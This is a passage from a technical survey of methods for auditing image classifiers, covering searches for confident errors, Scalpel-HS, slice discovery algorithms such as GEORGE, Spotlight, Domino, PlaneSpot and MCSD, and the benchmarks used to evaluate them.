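If all the errors were known in advance, the search could repeatedly pick the one that added most to U, and its total would be guaranteed to fall within a constant factor of the best possible. Because they aren't known, the search multiplies each image's possible gain by an estimated probability that the image is misclassified. The first estimates come from the classifier's confidence, and each new label updates the estimates for the whole cluster that image belongs to.

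On the cat and dog photographs, this search scored 46% higher on U than the bandit and reached 48% of the upper bound, which was the score of a search given the location of every error. Over all four datasets, three of which contained text, it averaged 60.9% of the upper bound. The bandit was at a disadvantage because its designers had not built it to maximise U. But the bandit also scored lower than a simple strategy that requested labels for the least confident predictions first. Since every prediction with confidence above 0.65 counted as confident, that strategy could find errors just above that threshold.

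Bansal and Weld use "explained" to mean only that an image resembles a known error. In their image experiment, they measured resemblance by comparing compressed pixel values. An image can count as explained even if the classifier labels it correctly.

### Comparing human descriptions with the classifier's embedding

Han and colleagues used captions to decide which images to check, and retrained the classifier after each round. Their photographs came from COCO, a public collection in which each picture has captions from five people. The classifier's training set had 1,000 images of birds, zebras and trains. The test set of about 1,000 images also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks.

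For each prediction with a confidence of at least 0.65, they made two lists of the 100 most similar test images, one using the embedding and the other using the nouns in the captions. A photograph of an aeroplane might be closest to birds in the embedding but to other aeroplanes according to the captions. They added the 100 images whose two lists agreed least to the training data, with labels taken from the captions, and retrained the classifier.

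Accuracy rose from 46% to 82% in ten rounds. It reached 83% in five when the researchers allowed only images from the three missing classes, though a real auditor would not know which classes those were. Much of this improvement probably came from adding examples of the missing classes. In the first round, 55 of the 100 selected images belonged to these classes, which was hardly better than chance because the classes made up 51% of the test set. After a few rounds, the classifier was less confident about its remaining errors on these classes, and ordinary active learning could then have found them.

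Han and colleagues report that their method found a larger number of confident errors than the methods of Lakkaraju and colleagues and of Bansal and Weld. However, the comparison counted the images each method selected, and only Han and colleagues' method needs captions for the whole test set before it can select any. The captions already existed in this experiment, but elsewhere someone would have to pay for them.

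### How many errors should a search find?

If a classifier gives 200 images a score of 80%, about 40 of the labels should be wrong. A search that finds 40 errors among them has discovered nothing except that 80% means 80%. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, argue that earlier searches ignored this, because they counted every error above 0.65 as a success. They use a measure called the Standardized Discovery Ratio:

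errors found ÷ sum of (1 − confidence) over the images checked.

For the 200 images, the denominator is 200 × 0.2 = 40. Finding 40 errors gives a ratio of 1, and finding 80 gives a ratio of 2.

They applied this measure to three classifiers, after adjusting each one's confidence scores to match its accuracy on validation images. The first classified cats and dogs but was trained without black cats. The second classified footwear and had overfitted its training images because it was trained for too long. The third classified faces as male or female and was trained on colour photographs but tested on black and white ones. The researchers ran every search 1,000 times on each classifier, with 50 label requests per run.

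On the animals and the footwear, the searches of Lakkaraju and colleagues and of Bansal and Weld both had ratios near 1. On the faces, their ratios were close to 2, but so was the ratio for random sampling, because the classifier was overconfident about black-and-white photographs in general. Bansal and Weld's search found more errors than random sampling, but it seems to have done so mainly by choosing images with lower confidence scores, where errors are common anyway.

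Bennette and colleagues proposed their own search, which looks for a small change to each image's pixels that makes the classifier switch to another label. It then requests labels for the images that needed much less change than others with similar confidence. On the cat and dog images, it found errors at four times the expected rate after 20 requests and at more than twice the expected rate after 50.

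The objection is a good reason not to use a count of errors to show that a search works, but a ratio of 1 does not mean that the errors are unrelated. Suppose that the 40 errors among the 200 images are exactly the 40 cats wearing collars. The scores are right on average, yet the classifier gets every cat with a collar wrong. Checking all 200 images gives a ratio of 1, whereas checking only the cats with collars gives 40 ÷ 8 = 5. Ratios near 1 therefore suggest that the earlier searches had not concentrated on groups like this within 50 requests, though such groups might still have existed.

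An apparent error may also be a mistake in the label. Both the searches and audits that use an existing labelled test set treat every label as correct. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested this assumption on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a widely used collection that people have since relabelled twice. According to one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share was 28% among images that a standard network misclassified, and 61% among images that all 66 networks in one comparison misclassified. The two relabellings differ on 14% of the images, but the pattern was the same under both. Most of a classifier's worst apparent mistakes can therefore be errors in the test set's labels.

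### Which pattern misleads the classifier?

Even when the errors are real, these searches return a set of images or a region of some feature space. Someone who has to decide when to distrust a classifier needs a statement such as "it misses collapsed lungs when there is no chest drain". The tabbies near a cage don't provide one, because the classifier might have responded to the stripes, the bars of the cage, the grey fur or something less obvious. The first errors that Bennette and colleagues found were mostly dogs with light fur or dogs on a light background, which leaves at least two possible explanations.

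The groups that Lakkaraju and colleagues form come with short descriptions of what their images share, but the algorithm selects these descriptions without knowing which features the classifier used. The researchers point out that a model may treat two images differently even if their features and confidence scores are similar. Bansal and Weld left combining discovery with explanation to future work.

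### Scalpel-HS: what the model should use and what it seems to use

*What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) introduces Scalpel-HS, a system built to supply the missing description. In one example, a classifier confidently labels a kitchen as a conference room. A heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the label most, suggests that the classifier used a chair and the ceiling. People would identify the room by its oven, microwave, counter and sink, which the classifier apparently overlooked.

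The system first extracts a scene graph from each image, which is a list of objects and relations such as "chair at table". It combines this list with visual features to compute an embedding, divides the images into groups, and picks a representative image from each group. Crowd workers then do two tasks with these images. In one, they correct the scene graph and mark the objects and relations that are essential for recognising the room. In the other, they draw boxes around the areas the heat map highlights and name what they see there.

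Comparing the answers gives triples. The triple (kitchen, missing oven, conference room) means the classifier labelled a kitchen as a conference room because it failed to use the oven. The triple (conference room, added sofa, living room) means a sofa led it to label a conference room as a living room. The system then applies each triple to other confident predictions in the same group, though no one has examined their heat maps.

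Nobody knows the true reason for an ordinary error, so Sharifi Noorian and colleagues planted nine reasons by removing images from the training data. For example, they removed images with beds from every class except bedrooms, and images with sofas from living rooms. They bought annotations for 300 images from each of two collections of indoor scenes. The table shows some results for one network on the larger collection, Places. Precision is the share of images assigned to a planted bias that were errors of that kind, and recall is the share of such errors that the system found.

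| Planted bias | Errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sofas in living rooms | 98 | 100% | 100% |
| Beds only in bedrooms | 618 | 94% | 63% |
| No wine glasses in dining rooms | 162 | 72% | 62% |
| No sinks in bathrooms | 60 | 28% | 50% |
| No "boy wearing shirt" in kindergartens | 47 | 10% | 15% |
| No "woman at table" in conference rooms | 16 | 9% | 25% |
| Chairs only in conference rooms | 9 | 16% | 11% |

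The system did worst on biases that caused few errors, which included both planted relations. On the second collection, it did much better on "boy wearing shirt", with 76% precision and 49% recall, but again did badly on "woman at table".

When the task was only to find confident errors, Scalpel-HS had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in all eight comparisons with other methods. On average, it scored 31% higher than the bandit method of Lakkaraju and colleagues. The bandit had higher recall in one comparison, and a method that looks for unusual images had slightly higher precision in another, although Sharifi Noorian and colleagues write that Scalpel-HS was best on every measure. Scalpel-HS also described errors that nobody had planted, such as hospital rooms labelled as bathrooms because of a sink and a counter.

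The triples depend on heat maps, which do not always show what a network used. Even an accurate heat map shows only where the classifier responded. A worker who sees a highlighted chair writes "chair", although the classifier may have responded to the upholstery or to the carpet behind it. The evidence that a classifier missed an oven is weaker still, because it is only the lack of a highlight on the oven. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues say that their system can work with any heat-map method, but these experiments used only SmoothGrad. Compared with the system without workers, the two human tasks together raised precision by 26% and recall by 10%. Compared with the heat-map task alone, also asking people what the model should use raised both precision and recall by 5%.

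The scene graphs are a second weak point, because the program that extracts them classified objects correctly only 33% of the time and relations 59% of the time. Workers correct these mistakes in the representative images, but only after the system has formed its groups from the uncorrected graphs. Extraction errors also affect the evaluation, because if the program overlooked a planted object in a test image, the researchers counted the resulting error as one they had not planted.

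They also had only indirect evidence that the classifiers had learned the planted biases, namely signs of overfitting during training. They did not add or remove an oven in a test image to see whether the label changed. A triple is best read as an untested hypothesis, though a more specific one than a cluster of images.

### Later systems

The same group's next system, *Perspective* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), had people judge what makes an image unusual for its class, regardless of which model might later classify it. The researchers used annotations of 10,000 images to derive 20 kinds of oddity, including strange contexts, hidden objects and bad lighting. Commercial image classifiers had trouble with the unusual images. The descriptions of oddity also largely matched the apparent reasons for the outputs of classifiers the researchers had trained themselves.

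More recent work replaces much of the crowd labour with models that relate images to words. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) describes a ship that a standard classifier confidently labels as an automobile because a road is visible. Scores for individual concepts lower the confidence in this label and point to the road. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) compares the concepts in correctly and incorrectly classified images of trucks. The largest differences often involved wheels or text, which suggests where the classifier goes wrong. But some comparisons unrelated to trucks, such as "mane" against "beak", also differed greatly. That could reflect an odd feature of the classifier or noise in the concept scores.

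Software can also judge which concepts matter. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) includes instructions for sorting a vocabulary into concepts that are relevant or irrelevant to a particular confusion. A concept is relevant if its meaning is associated with either the true class or the predicted one, so a road is relevant when a classifier mistakes a ship for an automobile. The metal token that revealed the hospital in the pneumonia study would count as irrelevant, even though a classifier can rely on it.

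*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) goes further than Scalpel-HS by experimenting on the images. Its agent, a program that plans and runs its own tests, can generate images from a written description, edit one aspect of an image, and measure how the classifier's confidence changes. An auditor who suspects that the classifier mistakes kitchens for conference rooms when there is no oven can use such tools to add one and see whether the prediction changes.

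## How automated methods group a classifier's errors

An auditor who has the correct label for every test image can list all of a classifier's errors on those images by comparing the labels with its predictions. The auditor still has to work out which errors belong together. Researchers call any subset of a dataset a slice. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that takes a classifier and a set of labelled images and returns slices that are each meant to have a high error rate and contain similar images.

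### Tables have named columns

Grouping errors is simplest when the data come as a table, because a computer can list combinations of column values and measure the model's error on each. For example, a model might do badly on rows where gender is "female" and degree is "PhD".

SliceFinder, introduced in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), first divides numeric columns into ranges, so that an age becomes "30 to 39". It then tests every slice defined by a single condition, such as "degree is PhD". A slice passes if the errors inside it exceed those outside by a set amount and by more than chance would explain. SliceFinder reports the slices that pass and adds a further condition only to those that fail, so it tends to produce short descriptions.

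Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected that this rule can hide the worst slices. If errors are somewhat high for everyone with a PhD, SliceFinder stops there, even if they are far higher for women with PhDs. SliceLine instead gives every slice a score:

score = α (slice error ÷ overall error − 1) − (1 − α) (n ÷ slice size − 1).

Both errors are averages, n is the number of rows, and α sets how much error counts relative to size. Suppose someone had recorded fur colour for the 10,000 test images in the earlier example, where the classifier got 40% of the 300 white dogs wrong and 4.1% of all images wrong. The error on white dogs is 9.7 times the average, but the dataset is 33 times the size of the slice. With α = 0.5 the score is −11.8, and SliceLine discards any slice with a score of zero or less. With α = 0.95 the score is 6.7. SliceLine therefore reports a rare blind spot only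 if the auditor gives error much more weight than size, which in this case means setting α above about 0.79.

Twenty yes/no columns allow almost 3.5 billion slices, because each slice can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore the column. SliceLine can skip most of them. Adding a condition never adds rows, so if only 80 rows describe people with a PhD and the minimum size is 100, every slice that requires a PhD is too small. SliceLine uses a similar limit on total error to skip slices that cannot beat the best ones found so far. It is therefore guaranteed to find the top-scoring slices, unlike SliceFinder.

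Neither system works well on raw images. As a table row, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 columns, with names like "red value at row 80, column 112". A high value there might come from a white dog, a snowfield or a wall, and moving the dog slightly to the left would change it, so no short list of conditions on pixels picks out white dogs. An embedding has far fewer columns and is less sensitive to such shifts, but its columns have no descriptive names either.

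### The common recipe for images

Methods for images therefore look for groups of nearby points instead of combinations of columns. They compute an embedding of each image, often compress it to fewer numbers, and divide the images into groups, taking the classifier's errors into account. Many then rank the groups so that a person can look at the worst first.

The grouping step often uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes the images as points in several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud has a centre, a spread and a share of the points. An image near the centre of one cloud almost certainly belongs to it, while an image between two clouds belongs partly to both.

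### GEORGE

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method for training classifiers to do better on their worst-performing group without anyone having to label the groups. GEORGE first estimates what the groups are.

GEORGE takes the embedding from the classifier itself and treats each true class separately, so it groups dogs only with other dogs. It then compresses each embedding in one of two ways. The first uses UMAP, a general-purpose technique designed to keep neighbouring points close together, to reduce the embedding to two numbers. The second keeps a single number, which measures how far the image lies on the correct or incorrect side of the classifier's boundary between two classes. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by this number amounts to picking out the images that the classifier got wrong or nearly wrong. They found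 it crude but effective on data with strong spurious cues, such as Waterbirds.

GEORGE then fits Gaussian mixtures with 2 to 10 groups to each class. It picks the number of groups with the best silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own group than to the next nearest one. Standard clustering often missed small groups, which were frequently the rare kinds of image with many errors. So when GEORGE uses UMAP, it also splits each group into five and keeps any piece that is large enough and has a better silhouette score than its images had before.

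When nobody has labelled the real groups, low accuracy on the worst group found by an automated method can signal a problem. On Waterbirds, a standard classifier had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 76.8% on the worst group found by GEORGE. Its accuracy on the true worst group was 63.3%, so GEORGE's groups showed a real problem but understated it.

### Spotlight

GEORGE divides up all the images, including those the classifier handles well. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, instead search the embedding for one region where the loss is high. Their algorithm places a centre somewhere in the embedding and gives image i the weight

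kᵢ = max(1 − τdᵢ², 0),

where dᵢ is the image's distance from the centre and τ sets how narrow the spotlight is. With τ = 0.25, an image one unit from the centre has a weight of 0.75, and anything two or more units away has a weight of 0. The algorithm moves the centre and adjusts τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible.

Without a minimum size, the spotlight would shrink to the single image with the highest loss. The weights must therefore add up to a minimum total, which d'Eon and colleagues set at 2% of the number of images. They found that much smaller spotlights were too selective to show any common theme and much larger ones were too inclusive. To find another region, the algorithm lowers the loss of each image in proportion to its weight and searches again.

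The researchers tried this on a classifier of perceived gender trained on FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 faces. Each of the five spotlights contained mostly one kind of image: faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, black faces in poor light, or Asian faces. The algorithm had no labels for any of these properties. The images with the highest individual losses showed no such pattern, and the images in each of GEORGE's three worst groups had little in common besides their label. The researchers made these comparisons mainly by looking at the images, although FairFace's labels confirmed the patterns of age and race.

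Spotlight also pools the classes, so it can find errors that cut across them. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, its spotlights included one of tools and one of dogs, both made up of classes that the network tended to confuse. GEORGE could not have found these because it never mixes classes. Its clustering also failed with only 50 validation images per class.

### Domino

Spotlight uses only the loss, which can be equally high for a dog labelled as a cat and a cat labelled as a dog. Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino to separate these two kinds of error. They first considered adding each image's loss to its embedding as one more number, but the other numbers outweighed it.

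Domino takes its embeddings from CLIP, a separate network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to give a picture and its description similar embeddings. If these are long, Domino compresses them to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images differ most. It then fits a mixture of 25 groups by maximising the log-likelihood

ℓ(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

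The symbols have the following meanings:

- i runs over the images and j over the groups, and φ stands for all the quantities that Domino estimates.
- P(Sⱼ) is group j's share of the images.
- zᵢ is the embedding of image i, and P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) is the height of group j's bell-shaped cloud at that point.
- yᵢ is the true label of image i, and P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) is the share of group j with that true label.
- ŷᵢ is the label that the classifier gave image i, and P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ) is the share of group j that received that label.
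- γ (gamma) is a weight that the user chooses.

An image contributes most to the likelihood when one group fits its embedding, true label and predicted label together. Domino starts with groups that each consist almost entirely of images with one combination of true and predicted label, such as dogs labelled as cats. It then calculates how strongly each image belongs to each group and uses those memberships to recompute every group's share of the images, centre, spread and mix of labels. It repeats these two steps, and each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged.

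To rank the groups, Domino compares how often each label occurs in a group with how often the classifier predicted it, and adds up the absolute differences. A group of dogs all classified as cats gets 2, the maximum. A group of ten dogs classified as cats and ten cats classified as dogs would get 0, although every prediction in it is wrong. The ranking therefore works only if opposite errors are in separate groups.

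### What gamma trades off

When γ = 0, Domino does not use the true and predicted labels and becomes an ordinary Gaussian mixture, which groups images by appearance alone. As γ grows, it gives more weight to whether images share the same labels. For example, suppose six photographs of dogs have embeddings of only two numbers each.

| Photograph | Embedding | Setting | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
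| A | (0, 0) | indoors | dog |
| B | (0, 1) | indoors | dog |
| C | (0, 2) | indoors | cat |
| D | (3, 0) | outdoors | dog |
| E | (3, 1) | outdoors | cat |
| F | (3, 2) | outdoors | cat |

To keep the arithmetic short, let there be two groups with equal shares and a spread of 1 in each direction, and let each photograph belong to one group only. (Domino estimates the shares and spreads, and allows partial membership.) All six true labels are "dog", so they have no effect. Leaving out constants that are the same for every grouping, the log-likelihood is

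−½ × (sum of squared distances to the group centres) + γ × (sum of the logarithms of the prediction shares).

Grouping by setting gives {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, with centres at (0, 1) and (3, 1). The squared distances to the centres add up to 4, so the first term is −2.0. In each group, two photographs share one prediction and the third has the other, which gives 2 ln(2/3) + ln(1/3) = −1.91. The total for both groups is −3.82, which is multiplied by γ.

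Grouping by prediction gives {A, B, D} and {C, E, F}. The squared distances now add up to 13.3, so the first term is −6.7. Every photograph in a group has the same prediction, so the shares are all 1 and their logarithms are 0.

| Grouping | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By setting | −2.0 | −5.8 | −40.2 |
| By prediction | −6.7 | −6.7 | −6.7 |

Grouping by setting has the higher likelihood until γ reaches about 1.2, and grouping by prediction has the higher likelihood above that. With a low γ, the auditor sees an outdoor group with two thirds of the photographs misclassified and an indoor group with one third misclassified. With a high γ, the auditor sees a group in which every photograph is misclassified but the settings vary. As in the earlier zebra example, that group's accuracy of zero does not mean that the classifier fails on all outdoor dogs, because D, an outdoor photograph,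 is in the other group.

Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10. This value is less extreme than it would be in the two-dimensional example here, because a real embedding contributes distances in 128 dimensions while the labels still contribute only two factors. They advise lowering γ when the groups seem incoherent and raising it when the groups contain too few errors. No formula gives the right value, so two auditors can choose different values and get different groups from the same classifier and images.

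### PlaneSpot

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* introduces PlaneSpot, a method based on the observation that clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions. PlaneSpot handles one true class at a time and uses scvis to compress each of the classifier's embeddings to two numbers. Biologists developed scvis to identify cell types, a task that also involves finding small groups among many points.

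PlaneSpot rescales the two numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and adds a third, the classifier's confidence in the true class multiplied by a weight. A picture of a dog that the classifier confidently mislabels therefore lies far from one it labels correctly, even if the two look alike. The weight serves a similar purpose to Domino's γ. PlaneSpot then groups the images with a Gaussian mixture and chooses the number of groups using a standard statistical criterion that penalises extra groups.

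Finally, PlaneSpot ranks each group by its error rate multiplied by its number of errors. A group of 50 images with 40 errors scores 0.8 × 40 = 32, and a group of 200 images with 60 errors scores 0.3 × 60 = 18. A group of one misclassified image has an error rate of 100% but scores only 1, so isolated mistakes end up at the bottom of the list.

### What an embedding can and cannot separate

No grouping algorithm can recover a distinction that is missing from the embedding it uses. The classifier's own embedding has an advantage because the classifier computes its prediction from that embedding alone. If white dogs and black dogs had the same distribution of embeddings, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that their embeddings are at least partly separate, and Sohoni and colleagues show that larger gaps require more separation.

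This guarantee is limited. In the white-dog example, white dogs make up 3% of the images and 29% of the errors, but nothing ensures that they lie apart from the other errors.

The classifier's embedding may also discard the information needed to separate a group of errors from other images. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to recognise the backgrounds in Waterbirds instead of the birds. Its embedding would mostly represent backgrounds, so a spotlight could not single out one type of bird. A region of images with lakes would include both landbirds that the network misclassifies and waterbirds that it classifies correctly.

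GEORGE and PlaneSpot avoid this problem by using the true labels. Among landbirds alone, those on water should form a separate group from those on land. But class labels do not help with differences within a class that the network never learned to detect. If a network cannot detect a kind of faint fracture, X-rays of it probably lie among the healthy ones, along with every other fracture the network missed.

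The type of network also affects how clearly groups of images separate in its embedding. Sohoni and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5, after removing 95% of the 8s from the training data. When they compared two networks, the digits within one class formed clear clusters in the embedding of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The digits were much less separate in the embedding of a simpler network without such filters.

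An outside model can supply distinctions that the classifier has lost. In CelebA, men make up 6% of the blond people. When GEORGE used the classifier's embedding, the group that best matched these men contained 88% of them, but only 14% of the group were blond men. With embeddings from BiT, a network trained on a very large collection of images, the best group was 93% blond men and contained 68% of them. Some of this improvement may have come from compressing BiT's embedding less, since GEORGE reduced the classifier's embedding to a single number but left BiT's at 2,048 numbers.

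The result was the opposite on handwritten digits. GEORGE found a group rich in 8s in 80% of runs with the classifier's own embedding and in none with BiT's. An auditor could not have used GEORGE's silhouette score to choose between the embeddings, because it was lower for BiT on every dataset, including CelebA.

Outside models also encode properties that the classifier never uses. Suppose that a classifier mislabels white dogs because it relies only on fur colour, while CLIP groups dogs mainly by breed. The white poodles, terriers and huskies would then fall into three groups, each mixed with correctly labelled dogs of other colours, and perhaps no group would have an error rate high enough to attract attention. Eyuboglu and colleagues also ask whether a method built on CLIP might be less likely to detect errors on underrepresented groups of people, because CLIP was trained on data from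 the web.

A direct comparison of embeddings used Domino's grouping step throughout. The score was the share of a group's ten most typical images that belonged to a planted blind spot. On ordinary photographs, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own embedding by nearly 15 percentage points. The difference was much smaller when the blind spot came from a spurious cue, as one would expect if a classifier encodes the cues it relies on.

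For chest X-rays, the embeddings were trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, because CLIP would probably represent such images badly. With simulated classifiers, the best of these embeddings reached 77% on the same measure, compared with 70% for BiT.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* reports experiments on synthetic images with blind spots defined by features such as colour, texture or background. The type of feature affected the success of PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own embedding, less than it affected the success of Domino and another method, which use an outside embedding. This is a reason to keep using the classifier's own embedding. An auditor who does not know what kind of blind spot to expect could reasonably run both types of method.

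### Measuring coherence without predefined groups

These methods pursue coherence only indirectly, by grouping points that lie close together. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure coherence without group labels. It makes the common assumption that images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, in embedding space. Straight-line distance can mislead on such a surface, because two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like points on different layers of a rolled-up sheet of paper.

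To follow the surface, the method links each image to its k nearest neighbours. Let qᵢⱼ be 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice S is

MC(S) = (1 ÷ |S|) · Σ qᵢⱼ,

where |S| is the number of images in S and the sum runs over all pairs in S. It equals the average number of an image's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. Larger slices naturally contain more of their images' neighbours, so Yu and colleagues compare methods on slices of the same size.

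Their algorithm, MCSD, searches for a slice that has both high loss and high compactness. It gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢ is the classifier's loss on image i and λ sets the importance of compactness. The weights may add up to no more than a fixed share of the dataset, and the images with the highest weights become the slice. With λ = 1, an isolated error with a loss of 4 adds 4 to the total, while an image with a loss of 2 and five links to images already in the slice adds 7. The algorithm can thus pass over a severe but isolated mistake, and it can include correctly labelled images that have many errors around them. However, adding an image never lowers the total, so MCSD fills its quota whether or not the classifier has a blind spot.

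Yu and colleagues tested it on 886 classifiers from Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark, all with planted blind spots. The table shows what share of the top ten images in the returned slice belonged to the planted blind spot.

| Cause of the blind spot | MCSD | Domino | Spotlight | PlaneSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | 47.4% | 36.2% | 32.3% | 26.1% |
| Rare kind of image | 61.1% | 52.5% | 28.7% | 18.1% |
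| Wrong labels | 60.6% | 51.7% | 43.2% | 29.4% |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, but this is weak evidence for the measure because MCSD maximises it. Compactness also ranked the other three methods in the same order as the table for rare images and wrong labels, which is better evidence. For spurious cues, however, it ranked Spotlight ahead of Domino.

The researchers then looked for blind spots that nobody had planted. A CelebA classifier labelled 76.4% of blond people correctly but only 33.8% of those in MCSD's slice, and the sampled pictures from that slice all showed men. Accuracy was lower in Spotlight's slice, at 26.3%, but that slice was less compact. For a network that locates objects in driving scenes, the slices for pedestrians and traffic lights both consisted of pictures taken at night. The researchers could not run Domino and PlaneSpot on this network because those methods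 need a classifier's predictions, whereas MCSD and Spotlight need only a loss.

The results on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, are harder to interpret. The classifier recognised 45.5% of ill patients overall and 31.5% of those in MCSD's slice, where every sampled image was a frontal view. This does not establish that the classifier does worse on frontal views, because the slice may exclude many frontal views that the classifier got right.

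### Sets of images without descriptions

SliceFinder and SliceLine define each slice with a description, such as "gender is female and degree is PhD". For images, the grouping step returns only a list of pictures, sometimes with a weight or a membership probability for each. Domino then looks for a phrase that matches each group, and other methods group errors by the training images that influenced them, but the grouping step itself doesn't name the groups. Konforti and colleagues similarly object that GEORGE, Spotlight and MCSD identify slices without explaining the underlying causes.

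Researchers wrote descriptions such as "faces in profile" and "pictures taken at night" after looking at the results. How well this works depends on the researchers' expertise. When d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on a pneumonia classifier, they could recognise X-rays with a letter "R" at the side and X-rays with very high contrast, but they could not say what the images in the other spotlights had in common. None of them was a radiologist, so they could not rule out that those images shared something medically important.

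## How often automated methods find real blind spots

When a slice discovery method returns a group of images with no obvious theme, it may have failed, or it may have found a blind spot that the auditor does not recognise. Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's blind spots, so the auditor cannot check the group against one.

A slice returned by a method can have a high error rate without being a real blind spot, since any collection of unrelated mistakes has an error rate of 100%. Researchers therefore test methods on blind spots they create themselves. They alter the training data so that a classifier will do badly on a chosen kind of image, run the method on that classifier, and check whether any of the returned slices matches that kind.

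### Three measures of success

Eyuboglu and colleagues, who designed Domino, use a measure called precision-at-10. For a planted blind spot B and a returned slice S,

precision-at-10 = (images from B among the ten most typical images of S) ÷ 10.

Most methods return several slices but are scored only on the one that best matches the planted blind spot. If the blind spot is white dogs and the best slice has seven white dogs among its top ten images, the method scores 0.7.

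When only the best match counts, luck can raise a method's score. Suppose that 5% of the images belong to the blind spot and that a method returns 25 random slices. About 90% of the time, at least one slice will have two or more of those images in its top ten, so a score of 0.2 may be due to chance.

The measure also ignores the rest of the slice and the blind spot. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues discuss an example where the planted blind spot was people wearing glasses, but Domino returned images of men wearing glasses. Such a slice can get a perfect score, yet an auditor might wrongly conclude from it that the classifier has a gender bias.

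Plumb and colleagues use two stricter measures. A returned slice belongs to a blind spot if a large enough share of its images come from that blind spot. A method covers a blind spot if all the slices that belong to it, taken together, contain a large enough share of its images. Then

discovery rate = blind spots covered ÷ all blind spots,

false discovery rate = returned slices that belong to no blind spot ÷ all returned slices.

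For example, let the only blind spot be 100 images of zebras, and let both thresholds be 80%. A method returns three slices:

| Slice | Images | Zebras | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly zebras with people | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Mostly zebras without people | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Mixed animals | 40 | 15 | 38% |

The slices with and without people both belong to the blind spot. Together they contain 85 of the 100 zebras, so the discovery rate is 1. The mixed slice belongs to no blind spot, so the false discovery rate is one third. Calculating the false discovery rate requires a complete list of blind spots, because a slice that belongs to no planted blind spot might belong to a natural one.

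### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a trained classifier and at least one planted blind spot. Of these, 984 use ordinary photographs, 221 use chest X-rays, and 30 use recordings of brain activity, which are not images. The researchers used spurious cues to plant the blind spots in 706 cases and used rare or mislabeled examples in the rest.

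Each case was supposed to contain a planted blind spot. Domino found it in 36% of the cases, and no earlier method found it in more than 23%.

Rare kinds of image were generally the hardest to find. On photographs with rare or mislabelled kinds, Domino's grouping step had an average precision-at-10 of 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best method. But on spurious cues, it did worse than a baseline that only sorts images by their true and predicted labels. If a strong cue causes most of the errors, a group such as all the cats labelled as dogs will already consist largely of images from the planted blind spot, so clustering adds little.

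Some of the misses may not be failures, because a trained classifier can have blind spots that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding one. To remove this ambiguity, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated classifiers. On photographs, the simulated classifiers were right 40% of the time on images in the planted blind spot and 75% of the time on other images, where errors were random. Methods often scored higher on the simulated classifiers, perhaps partly because the gap in accuracy was larger than in many trained ones.

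The answer key also wrongly lists some kinds of image as blind spots. Yu and colleagues checked the 886 publicly available cases, many of which have more than one planted kind of image, and found that the classifier was more accurate on some of these kinds than it was overall. They therefore scored each case only on the kind that the classifier handled worst.

### SpotCheck and the move to photographs

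Plumb and colleagues wanted classifiers whose blind spots they knew completely, so they generated simple pictures of squares, circles, rectangles and text. Their framework, SpotCheck, varies features such as colour, size, stripes and background. The classifier has to tell whether a picture contains a square. A blind spot is a combination of features, such as a striped blue square with orange text on a speckled background. Every training image with that combination has the wrong label, while all test images are labelled correctly.

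They trained 100 classifiers this way, each with its own dataset and one to three blind spots. The classifiers were about 99% accurate outside those blind spots and almost always wrong inside them, so they could have had few others.

The researchers then ran a similar test on photographs from COCO. These classifiers had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted blind spots were kinds of picture such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Training on wrong labels did not always create the blind spots. Of 90 attempts, 65 produced a classifier whose recall (the share of, say, animal pictures that it recognised) was at least 20 percentage points lower on every planted kind. The thresholds were 80% for the synthetic pictures and 50% for the photographs.

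| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic | False discovery rate, synthetic | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
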